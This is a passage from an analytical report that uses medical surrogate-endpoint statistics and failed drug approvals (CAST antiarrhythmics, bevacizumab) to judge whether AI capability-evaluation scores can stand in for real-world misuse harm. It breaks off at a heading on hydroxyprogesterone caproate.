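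Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way around this in 2002. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it. They group patients by this pair of values and call each group a principal stratum. The treatment can't change a patient's pair, just as it can't change their age or sex, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is fair.

Frangakis and Rubin set two requirements for a surrogate, which Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*. The first is causal necessity, which means that the treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it has affected the surrogate. If the surrogate is tumour shrinkage and the true endpoint is survival, the drug should not change survival in patients whose tumours would shrink with or without it, or in patients whose tumours would not shrink either way. The second is that the surrogate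 should predict the true endpoint well in a future study that measures only the surrogate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds a condition that Gilbert and Hudgens named causal sufficiency, which requires that a treatment that affects the surrogate also affect the outcome.

Nobody can observe both halves of the pair. If a patient takes the drug and the tumour shrinks, we don't know whether it would have shrunk anyway. Researchers therefore have to estimate the strata using further assumptions, which they often can't test with the data. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, nevertheless turned the idea into a measure of how well a treatment's effects on a biomarker predict its effects on the clinical endpoint.

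Principal surrogacy doesn't require the surrogate to cause the outcome. That suits evaluation branches, because attackers never use the branch and its score can't cause harm. The score is at best a sign of a capability that the production model shares. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point about total cholesterol, which may only be a marker for whichever blood fat causes the damage.

### The surrogate paradox

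In the example with the biology papers, the mitigation lowered the score and lower scores meant less harm, yet harm went up. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets the earlier criteria, including principal surrogacy. We therefore can't tell whether a treatment helps or harms just from knowing that it improves the surrogate and that a better surrogate improves the outcome. The most notorious real case is that of heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

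VanderWeele (2013) identified three ways it can arise. The first is a direct effect that outweighs the indirect one, as with the lighter screening.

The second is confounding, where some other factor makes the surrogate and the outcome move together. Suppose the number of harmful incidents a year is H = 10U − 0.1S, where U is the number of users in millions and S is the score. Harm might fall as the score rises because a model that knows more biology is better at recognising a disguised request for a weapon. A weak model with a score of 40 and one million users causes 6 incidents a year, while a strong one with a score of 60 and two million users causes 14. Comparing the two would suggest that higher scores bring more harm. But if the developer cuts the strong model's score to 50 and it keeps the same number of users, incidents rise from 14 to 15.

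The third is a lack of transitivity. A treatment may improve the surrogate in some people while the surrogate matters to the outcome in others. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure by 10 points in 90 patients who were in no danger and raise it by 20 points in 10 patients who are prone to strokes. Average blood pressure would fall by 7 points, but strokes would increase. Something similar could happen within a branch's score. After retraining, the model might answer 15 fewer questions correctly on textbook virology and five more on the laboratory steps where attackers get stuck. On a test with 100 questions, its score would fall by ten points even though it had become more dangerous.

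*Criteria for surrogate end points* proposed stricter kinds of surrogate that avoid the paradox, and statisticians have since looked for conditions that are easier to check. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of three that together rule it out, from work by Parast and colleagues. When higher values of both measures are better, they are:

- In each treatment group, patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
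- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, not just its average.
- At every value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The last condition is weaker than Prentice's fourth criterion because it allows the treatment to bypass the surrogate as long as the bypass does no harm. A developer who wants to claim only that a mitigation won't make things worse could aim for this condition by keeping the classifiers, access rules and tools at least as strict as before. In the example, the developer relaxed the screening at the same time, and harm was three incidents higher at any given score. Even strict safeguards can't guarantee the condition, because users may respond to a weaker model in ways the developer didn't plan, such as moving to a less protected model.

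Some newer methods use data to test for the paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) mentions testable conditions, nearly necessary and sufficient, that Yin and colleagues derived in 2020. It also cites work by Hsiao and colleagues on how far the assumptions can fail between one study and the next before the paradox appears.

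### Applying the criteria to a model release

For a model release, the treatment could be the release itself, compared with no release, or a change such as a mitigation. The table uses a mitigation. The surrogate is the branch's score, and the true endpoint is harm through the deployed system. The patient has no obvious counterpart. It might be a user or an attempted attack, but neither has its own branch score.

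| Requirement | Meaning for a model release | Can the developer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects the true endpoint | The mitigation changes the amount of harm | Rarely, because serious harm is so uncommon |
| Treatment affects the surrogate | The mitigation changes the branch's score | Yes, by making one branch with it and one without |
| Surrogate predicts the true endpoint | Harm is greater where the score is higher | Not within one release, because all users of a version share one score |
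| Treatment makes no difference at a given surrogate value | Two systems with the same score cause the same harm, with or without the mitigation | No |
| Causal necessity | A mitigation that leaves the score unchanged leaves harm unchanged | No, and it is false for any effective safeguard outside the model |

A developer can observe both S(0) and S(1) by copying a model, applying the mitigation to one copy, and testing a branch of each. Frangakis and Rubin could never observe both for the same patient, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

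The advantage doesn't extend to harm. In the eye trial, each patient had both a six-month result and a one-year result, and both treatment groups contained people who had lost vision early and people who hadn't. That overlap allowed the comparison within each row. With a branch, all users of the original model share its score of 60, and all users of the mitigated model share its score of 50. Anyone who knows the score therefore also knows whether the developer applied the mitigation, so no amount of incident data can separate the effect of the score from the effect of the mitigation.

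The worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer observes 12 incidents a year before the mitigation and 13 afterwards, and knows both scores. Those figures fit H = 0.2S + 3T, but they fit H = 18 − 0.1S just as well:

18 − 0.1 × 60 = 12 and 18 − 0.1 × 50 = 13

Under the first equation, the proportion explained is −2, and the developer should keep the biology papers out of the training data and restore the screening. Under the second, the proportion is 1, there is no direct effect, and removing the papers caused the extra harm, so the same data support the opposite decision. We could calculate the direct effect earlier only because we assumed the equation.

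Training more branches wouldn't help. Five branches trained with different seeds would give five scores for one release, but still only one count of incidents. The developer could instead record how much dangerous help each user gets from the production model. That would give each user a separate measurement, but it would replace the branch's score with a different surrogate, and very few users would go on to cause serious harm.

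Some uses of language models as surrogates have the necessary data. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes replacing real users' clicks with a model's predictions in experiments that compare two versions of a headline. Each headline, drawn from an archive of thousands of experiments, has both a prediction and an actual click rate. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the true effect. Spotify then used past experiments to correct them. A simple linear correction still missed the true effect by 3.8 standard errors, while more flexible methods came within sampling error of it.

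Spotify's correction assumes that the prediction captures everything about a headline that affects clicks, and that the relationship between predictions and clicks stays the same in new experiments. Spotify could partly test both assumptions on old headlines, but it concludes that nobody can verify them for a new kind of change. A developer releasing a more capable model with new safeguards is making a new kind of change, and has no comparable archive for even a partial test. The remaining option is trial-level surrogacy, which treats each release as one observation, with one score and one amount of harm, and looks for a pattern across many releases.

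## Statistical criteria across many trials

A trial-level analysis plots each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can measure only the surrogate in a new trial and use the line to estimate the likely effect on the true endpoint. Daniels and Hughes proposed a method of this kind in 1997. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) presents another, which measures how closely the points follow the line.

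### One point per trial

Buyse and colleagues work in two stages. They first estimate two numbers for each trial, the effect on the surrogate (a) and the effect on the true endpoint (b). They then treat these pairs as draws from a wider population of trials and estimate how strongly a and b vary together:

trial-level R² = (covariance of a and b)² ÷ (variance of a × variance of b)

This is the share of the variation in b explained by a straight-line prediction from a. A value of 1 means the line predicts b exactly, and 0 means it does no better than using the average b for every trial. They also calculate an individual-level R², the squared correlation between the two endpoints among patients after adjusting for trial and treatment. They call a surrogate valid only if both values are close enough to 1.

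A single trial gives one point. Researchers could draw a line through that point and the origin, but they would not know how far from the line the next trial might fall.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival. Four trials gave too few data points, so they split the two larger trials by treatment centre, which gave 50 points in all. Trial-level R² was 0.94 and individual-level R² was 0.89. On the same data, Freedman's proportion explained was 146%.

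They also used the two larger trials to predict the results of the smaller ones. In one of the smaller trials, the drugs' effect on progression implied an effect on survival of 0.17 on a logarithmic scale, and the observed effect was 0.14. Both figures had standard errors of about 0.13, so the close match was partly luck.

Splitting trials by centre gives more data points without adding new treatments. All 50 points come from comparisons of the same two drug combinations, so they can't show whether progression would predict survival under a different kind of drug.

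The results were worse in the macular degeneration trial, whose 36 centres gave a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level R² of 0.48. Buyse and colleagues judged both too low. The correlation of about 0.7 between patients' vision at six months and at one year leaves about half the variation unexplained, although it had looked strong.

### Cut-offs and the surrogate threshold effect

There is no settled threshold for how close to 1 trial-level R² must be. The most explicit rule is in *Surrogatendpunkte in der Onkologie* (2011), a report by IQWiG, the institute that assesses the benefits of treatments for Germany's health system. The report sets cut-offs for the correlation between the treatment effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome, which is the square root of trial-level R².

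| 95% confidence interval for the correlation | Status of the surrogate | What an effect on the surrogate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end is 0.85 or more | Valid | An effect on the outcome that matters to patients |
| Upper end is 0.7 or less | Not valid | Nothing about that outcome |
| Anything else | Unclear | It depends on the size of the effect |

These verdicts require a highly reliable validation study, and weaker studies support weaker conclusions.

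A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to an R² of 0.72, and a correlation of 0.7 to an R² of 0.49. The two scales are easy to confuse. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* presents IQWiG's correlation cut-offs as R² cut-offs, which would make the rule much stricter, and calls them arbitrary. IQWiG acknowledges that no cut-off is generally accepted. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* accepts an R² of 0.6, while *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* labels anything above 0.5 "good". The choice of criterion can change the verdict on a surrogate. For the eye trial, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.72 to 0.93, so the surrogate's status would be unclear under IQWiG's rule, whereas Buyse and colleagues rejected it.

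An R² is also hard to use in practice, because a regulator can't tell from it how large an effect on the surrogate needs to be. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, therefore proposed reporting the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. If the threshold for a cancer drug were a three-month delay in progression, we could infer little about survival from a one-month delay, but a five-month delay would support a prediction of longer survival.

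IQWiG uses this threshold when a surrogate's validity is unclear. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect on the surrogate lies above the threshold, IQWiG may accept "proof" of an effect on the outcome. If only the 80% interval does, it may accept an "indication", its next grade down. If neither interval does, it draws no conclusion about the outcome.

Few surrogates reach this standard. IQWiG reviewed 21 publications on surrogates in colon and breast cancer and found none that consistently met recognised quality criteria. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) simulated five trials of 1,000 patients each, with a drug that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30%. Although the true correlation was 0.85, the threshold method reached "proof" only about 40% of the time. Buch and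 Schönstein work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser rules, but their result is mostly due to having only five trials, each of which supplies one data point.

Small collections of trials can also make a poor surrogate look good. In simulations using a different set of criteria, *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) found that a surrogate with a true trial-level association of only 0.65 passed as fully validated 28% of the time. A surrogate with an association of 0.95, which should have passed, failed in a quarter of the simulations.

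### Why one level can hold without the other

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to AI products. Schultzberg works at Spotify, where teams often change a product by rewriting a prompt or swapping the model. They can score the new version on a set of test tasks within hours, but they need an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version, to learn how it affects users. Schultzberg treats each change as a trial, with the test score as the surrogate and users' behaviour as the true endpoint.

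The paper proves that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent. Suppose a company makes four changes, each of which affects users only through the score.

| Change | Effect on the score | Effect on the outcome per point of score | Total effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Prentice's criteria hold within every change, because the score accounts for the change's whole effect on the outcome. Across changes, however, a one- or two-point rise in the score is as likely to accompany a worse outcome as a better one. Trial-level R² is zero, so the score is useless for deciding what to release.

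Now suppose every change has the same average effect on the score as on the outcome. One change raises both by 1 and another raises both by 2, so trial-level R² is 1. Within each change, however, individual users' scores and outcomes vary independently around their averages. A user's score therefore only roughly indicates which version they had, and knowing the version still helps predict their outcome. Prentice's fourth criterion fails, even though a change's average effect on the score perfectly predicts its average effect on the outcome.

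This independence helps with evaluation branches. A developer can't test them for individual-level surrogacy, but a trial-level analysis needs only the change in the branch's score and the change in harm.

### How measurement noise hides the relationship

Schultzberg's main example is a customer-support assistant that its company has changed 200 times. For each change, the company knows how much the share of replies judged correct rose or fell. It also has an A/B test of how many customers got their problem solved without needing a human agent or coming back within a week.

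The company measures both effects with error. If the errors are independent, they don't alter the covariance between the two effects on average, but they add to both variances, which are in the denominator of R². Therefore

observed R² = true R² × [variance of a ÷ (variance of a + noise in a)] × [variance of b ÷ (variance of b + noise in b)]

In the example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and measuring them adds noise with a variance of 1. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and the noise in the A/B tests adds another 0.09. With a true R² of 0.6,

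observed R² = 0.6 × 4/5 × 0.09/0.18 = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

The company would think the scores accounted for a quarter of the variation in outcomes when they really accounted for 60%.

The remedy is to subtract the noise from both variances before calculating R². In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. The corrected estimate was still typically off by 0.17 in a single simulation.

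The correction fails if the two errors are correlated, for example because the company calculates the score and the outcome from the same customer sessions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.98. The ovarian cancer data could have this problem, because both effects come from the same patients. When Buyse and colleagues used a model that allows for correlated errors, R² was still 0.95, but its standard error rose from 0.017 to 0.098.

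### A threshold for releasing without a test

Schultzberg turns the corrected figures into a rule. The company releases a change without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%, rejects it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and otherwise runs the test. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the release threshold is

mean effect on the score + (z√v − mean effect on the outcome) × A ÷ c

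The terms have these values in the example:

- The mean effects are 0.5 percentage points on the score and 0.05 on the outcome.
- A is the variance of the measured score effects, including noise, so A = 4 + 1 = 5.
- c is the covariance of the true effects, √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465.
- v is the variance that remains in the outcome effect once we know the measured score effect, 0.09 − c²/A ≈ 0.047.
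- z is 1.28, the value for a 10% risk.

The threshold is therefore

0.5 + (1.28 × √0.047 − 0.05) × 5 ÷ 0.465 ≈ 2.94 points

Replacing z with −z gives the rejection threshold, −3.02 points. The company releases any change that raises the measured score by at least 2.94 points, rejects any that lowers it by at least 3.02, and tests everything in between.

Under this rule, the developer releases 14% of its changes and rejects 6% without a test, but it still has to test the other 80%, even though an R² of 0.6 would count as valid under one of the cancer reviews' standards. The release threshold rises to 4.84 points if R² is 0.3 and falls to 1.85 if R² is 0.9. A noisier score also raises the threshold, to 5.18 points if the score's standard error doubles from 1 point to 2.

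These figures assume that the company knows the true means and variances. In reality it has to estimate them from past changes, and the estimated threshold can be too low. Schultzberg simulated this with a stricter target of at most 5% of released changes failing to help. The rule missed the target in 20% of simulated histories with 100 past changes, 13% of those with 200, and 6% of those with 400. In the worst case, almost 17% of released changes failed to help.

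### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg then tried the method on real data from the Upworthy archive, the collection of headline experiments that Spotify had used in its earlier work. Schultzberg started with 4,873 experiments, dropped those with faulty randomisation or too few readers, and kept one change per experiment, which left 183. A language model rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of people who clicked.

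R² was 0.023 after correction for noise. Noise would have lowered it by only about a third, so it can't explain the low figure. The release threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible improvement is 100, so the rule would send every headline change to an A/B test.

The outcome here was clicks rather than safety, and the ratings were not designed to predict clicks. A headline can attract readers by withholding information that would raise its clarity rating. We therefore can't conclude from this result that AI evaluations generally fail to predict outcomes. The result does show that the rule can identify and reject an uninformative score.

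### Pooling unlike changes

A team with too few comparable changes may want to combine different kinds. Suppose it has made equal numbers of small prompt edits and large model upgrades. Within each group, the effects on the score and the outcome are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The average effect on both measures is −3 for the prompt edits and +3 for the upgrades.

When the team pools the groups, the difference between them adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance:

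pooled R² = 9² ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.81

The score only distinguishes upgrades from edits and doesn't indicate which upgrades are better, even though it appears to be an excellent surrogate.

In a more realistic simulation, Schultzberg combined a group whose R² was 0.72 with one whose R² was 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27, which described neither group. Under the pooled rule, more than 10% of the changes released in the weaker group failed to help, against a target of 5%. A rule fitted to that group alone would have required testing every change.

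Schultzberg calls comparisons of benchmark scores across whole models the extreme case of this mistake. Among models of very different ability, almost any test score will correlate with almost any measure of usefulness or danger. A developer could plot virology scores against misuse across all models from the weakest to the strongest and find a strong correlation, but that correlation might not help it choose between two versions of its latest model.

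The groups may also be unknown. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker relationship. The R² estimate was about right for all the changes together, but 26% of released changes failed to help, against a target of 10%. Checking known categories separately might not have revealed the problem.

### Biased automated judges

Companies often use a language model to judge test answers. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate on the old and new versions, it multiplies every difference between them by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, so a true improvement of 2 points is measured as 1.7 points. This does no harm as long as the factor stays the same from one change to the next.

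Suppose instead that the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because they are in an unfamiliar style. If 65% of the new version's answers are good, the judge misses an extra 3% of them, or 1.95 points. The measured effect is

0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points

A real improvement now looks like a slight deterioration, and adding test questions makes this wrong result more precise. Schultzberg proposes fixing this by having people label a sample of answers from both versions, so that the company can estimate the judge's accuracy on each.

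Fine-tuning makes this hazard more likely for branches because it can change a model's writing style as well as its knowledge, as with the one-letter answers that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. If a mitigation shortened a branch's answers and the judge scored short answers as a lack of knowledge, the mitigation would seem to have removed knowledge that was still there.

### Losing the outcome data

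Once a company starts releasing high-scoring changes on their scores alone, it stops learning whether those changes work, because it collects outcome data only on the mid-range changes it still A/B tests. Meanwhile, teams may find ways to raise the score without helping users.

In Schultzberg's simulations of this, true score gains beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users from the seventh round of decisions onwards. The company kept releasing about 19 of every 150 changes, but 31% of those released failed to help, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

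The proposed remedy is random audits, in which the company runs A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise have released based on their scores. Auditing 40% of these changes detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four rounds after it began. The number of releases that failed to help fell from 59 to 23 per simulation. The selection has to be random because a team that chose which changes to audit might pick the ones it already trusted.

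For a branch, an audit would mean randomly choosing some of the models or mitigations cleared on the basis of their scores and measuring the outcome anyway, perhaps through a full uplift trial. The small number of releases would make this slow. Schultzberg's simulated company audited seven or eight releases a round and needed roughly 27 audits to notice the problem. A developer that cleared five models a year and audited two would take more than 13 years to complete that many.

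A developer's existing records may already have this gap, because it has probably released only models that passed some earlier safety check. This filter can make the relationship look stronger than it is, although it narrows the range of scores and so might be expected to do the opposite. This happens when the noise correction subtracts more variation than the remaining data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 looked like 1. The developer can correct for the filter only if it knows the rule. Outsiders can't do this for OpenAI's gpt-oss decision because OpenAI didn't disclose its thresholds.

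### What would count as a trial for a branch

To apply these methods to branches, a developer would need many pairs of effects, each made up of a change in the branch's score and the resulting change in harm. At least three kinds of events could provide these pairs.

| Possible trial | Effect on the score | Effect on harm | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | New model's branch minus old model's branch | Harm after the release minus harm before | Users, safeguards and rival models change at the same time |
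| Applying a mitigation, such as training a model to forget hazardous facts | Branch with the mitigation minus branch without it | Difference between users randomly given each version | Serious harm is too rare to show a difference |
| Filtering the training data | Branch of the filtered model minus branch of the unfiltered one | Difference between users randomly given each model | The developer has to train the model twice |

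Testing the mitigation comes closest to a drug trial, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can randomly assign users to versions, if it is willing to give some of them the more dangerous one. If the weights are open, the company can't control who uses which version.

Classifiers can't serve as trials of this kind because they leave the branch's score unchanged. They also have to stay the same across trials. If a developer adds stronger classifiers whenever a branch scores higher, the most capable models may cause the least harm, and the line could slope the wrong way.

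Buyse and colleagues had too few trials, so they split them by cancer centre, and each centre measured both effects on its own patients. This doesn't work for a branch. If a developer splits a release by country or type of customer, the amount of harm differs between groups, but the change in the branch's score is the same for all of them. The new points form a vertical line, which can't show whether larger score changes go with more harm.

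### How many releases a developer would need

Schultzberg's simulations used between 100 and 400 past changes. Anthropic introduced four models between June and November 2026 (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2), which is a fast pace for a single developer. Even at ten models a year, a developer would need 10 years to reach 100 models and 40 years to reach 400, and by then the first models would have little in common with the latest.

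Suppose a developer has only ten releases, measures everything without error, and finds a correlation of 0.9 between changes in score and changes in harm. The usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, which IQWiG would class as unclear. With the same correlation, the developer would need about 86 releases for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.85.

Counting harm also introduces a great deal of noise. Take the earlier example in which incidents rose from 12 a year to 13. If incidents occur independently, the difference between two such counts has a variance of about 25 from chance alone. Suppose the true effects of different releases have a variance of 9, meaning that a typical release raises or lowers the total by about three incidents relative to the average. With a true R² of 0.6 and the same reliability of 0.8 for the scores,

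observed R² = 0.6 × 0.8 × 9/(9 + 25) ≈ 0.13

In principle the developer could correct for this, but with ten releases the correction would be extremely unstable.

A developer could reduce the noise by counting more frequent outcomes, such as attempts at misuse or everyday misbehaviour like the kinds whose production rates OpenAI has forecast. It would then need separate evidence that these milder outcomes predict serious harm. Mitigations could supply more data points than releases, since a developer can try dozens of them on one model, but a line fitted to them might not hold for a new model.

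### Whether developers can pool their models

The obvious way to get more releases is to combine several developers' releases. This requires the releases to be exchangeable, meaning that all of them, and the next release, come from one population with the same relationship between score and harm. Schultzberg calls this the paper's strongest assumption.

Models from different developers may well violate it. Their branches may have had very different amounts of training, so a ten-point rise could represent different gains in ability. The developers may also use different questions and judges. Even if two models have identical scores, one whose weights anyone can download will have different users and safeguards from one that requires an identity check. Pooling models across developers could create a strong relationship where none exists, as with the prompt edits and model upgrades, or hide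 a real one.

In medicine, IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) normally accepts a surrogate only for comparable treatments, such as drugs that work in a similar way. By that standard, evidence for a surrogate from data filters wouldn't automatically apply to mitigations that make a model forget things after training, even at the same company.

*A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) describes a compromise between pooling all groups and analysing each one alone. Its model lets the surrogate relationship differ between classes of treatment but assumes that the classes are partly alike. Applied to AI, such a model would estimate a separate line for each developer and pull the lines towards one another where the data are sparse. With three or four releases per developer, though, the result would depend heavily on how similar the analyst assumed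 the developers to be.

Pooling also can't provide evidence about models more capable than any yet released. Schultzberg's rule assumes that each extra point of score has the same effect throughout the range. Suppose novices fail to make a pathogen until a model can guide them through every step. Scores could then rise from 40 to 70 over many releases with no change in harm, and a line fitted to those releases would predict no change at 80 either, even if a model scoring 80 could guide novices through every step.

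## Drug approvals in which the surrogate endpoint misled

No developer has enough releases to check a branch's score against harm in the way statisticians recommend. Drug regulators often lack comparable evidence and sometimes accept a surrogate without it. In the first three cases below, the FDA approved drugs because of their effect on a surrogate. Later trials found that two heart drugs were killing patients, that a cancer drug did not prolong life, and that a drug meant to prevent early births did not prevent them. The reasoning from surrogate to outcome failed at a different step in each case.

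### Encainide and flecainide

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Suppressing the extra beats seemed likely to prevent some of these deaths, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them very well.

Pink Sheet's *B-M's Enkaid Should Be Approved for Symptomatic Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes the evidence that Bristol-Myers, which made encainide, presented to the FDA's advisers. In one trial, 125 patients took a placebo or one of three doses. After two weeks, the median reduction in extra beats was 86% at the highest dose, while patients on placebo had 11% more than before. The four trials that persuaded the committee included only about 450 patients in total. The FDA approved encainide in December 1986. According to Pink Sheet, it approved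 both drugs for mild as well as life-threatening disturbances of heart rhythm.

The FDA's advisers already knew that evidence about deaths was missing. In 1984 they had recommended a related drug, mexiletine, only for patients with symptoms. Pink Sheet reports that one of them, Raymond Woosley, attributed this restriction to the lack of mortality studies.

Researchers ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to fill the gap, and *Preliminary report* (1989) gave its first results. The researchers first gave encainide, flecainide or moricizine to 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

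After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). This is about 46 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. They had enrolled only patients in whom the drugs suppressed the beats, so a failure to suppress them could not explain the extra deaths.

The earlier trials were far too small and short to reveal the danger. About 94 people took encainide in the two-week trial. If their extra risk of death had been the same as in CAST, and constant over time, we would expect about 0.2 extra deaths among them.

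By CAST's final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Disturbed heart rhythm caused most of the extra deaths, but 17 patients on the drugs died of other heart problems, compared with five on placebo. Most of these deaths followed a new heart attack. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so a safety check based on them would have missed the harm.

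Prentice's fourth criterion failed here. If suppressing extra beats had accounted for the drugs' whole effect on survival, the treated patients should have done better. They did worse, so the drugs must have harmed them in some other way. This is the standard example of the surrogate paradox. We can't tell from CAST whether suppression helped. Suppression might have saved 10 lives per 1,000 patients while the drugs' other effects killed 56, or it might have saved none while they killed 46.

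Moricizine continued into a second trial, which researchers also stopped early because patients on the drug had excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and little chance of a long-term benefit, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Before the second trial ended, the FDA had responded to the first CAST results by planning not to approve two related drugs for symptomatic arrhythmias, since it could not rule out a similar result. Advisers had unanimously recommended one of the two for approval as recently as November 1988, according to Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*.

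We don't know how many people encainide and flecainide killed outside the trial. Ted Weiss, a congressman who chaired a hearing on the approvals, cited an estimate of up to 3,000 deaths among patients whose arrhythmias were not life-threatening, but it came from an informal survey of cardiologists. National statistics don't help, because 3,000 deaths over several years would be hard to see among the hundreds of thousands of coronary deaths in the US each year. The US death rate from coronary disease fell steadily throughout the period, with no visible change as sales of the drugs rose and then collapsed.

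*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the trial's result too widely, to patients with forms of heart disease that the trial never studied. A surrogate that fails in one group of patients may not fail in others.

### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, was already an approved treatment for other cancers when the FDA considered it for breast cancer. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Doctors judge growth mostly from scans. Delaying it ought to give patients more time, and Institute for Progress reports that in advanced colorectal cancer the measure predicts overall survival very well. (IQWiG's reviewers were less impressed by the evidence in colon cancer.)

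The FDA granted bevacizumab accelerated approval in February 2008 because of a trial called E2100. Adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel had delayed progression by a median of 5.5 months but had not significantly lengthened life. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but several of them thought a delay this long was a benefit in itself, and the survival data made a harmful effect unlikely.

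As a condition of approval, Genentech had to submit results from two more randomised trials, AVADO and RIBBON1. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) compares the results. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of progression with bevacizumab divided by the rate without it, so a lower number means a larger effect.

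| Trial | Chemotherapy | Median delay in progression | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 |
| RIBBON1 | Taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but the later ones were much smaller than the first. Pazdur suggests that E2100 may have produced a "random high". The researchers had stopped the trial after 357 of a planned 546 events, and an estimate based on fewer events varies more. Genentech instead attributed the difference to bevacizumab working especially well with paclitaxel, but the FDA found no evidence for this.

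None of the three trials showed longer survival with bevacizumab. In a pooled analysis of 2,447 patients from these trials, median survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 26.4 months without it. The drug also caused serious side effects, including bleeding, perforations and strokes. According to the FDA, it caused the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials.

Many patients and their families wrote to the FDA to say that bevacizumab had helped. FDA's *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010) explains that the agency could not rely on these accounts because the patients were also having chemotherapy, which might have been responsible. Genentech requested a hearing, at which the advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision*. The FDA withdrew its approval of the drug for breast cancer on 18 November 2011, as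 RAPS's *Agency Releases Rationale Behind Withdrawal* records.

Bevacizumab delayed progression but had no detectable effect on survival, so the surrogate failed at the trial level. One possible reason is that progression came at about nine months and death at about 27, which left a long time for later treatments and other causes to affect survival.

Even this case doesn't prove that progression-free survival is a bad surrogate in breast cancer. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Bevacizumab in First-Line Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2020) looked for a relationship between the two effects across the available trials. The estimated slope was 0.43 with a standard error of 0.81, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 2.0, wide enough to include both no relationship and a strong one. The review concludes that seven trials are too few to settle the question, and that trials measuring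 outcomes patients care about would have been more efficient. It also finds that the FDA's decisions to approve and then withdraw were consistent with the evidence at each point.

Companies wanted to know how large a delay in progression would have been enough. The FDA's commissioner declined to set a cut-off, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Decision Leaves Lingering Uncertainty As To Threshold Level*. A surrogate threshold effect would provide one, but estimating it takes more trials than the FDA had.

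### Hydroxyprogesterone caproate

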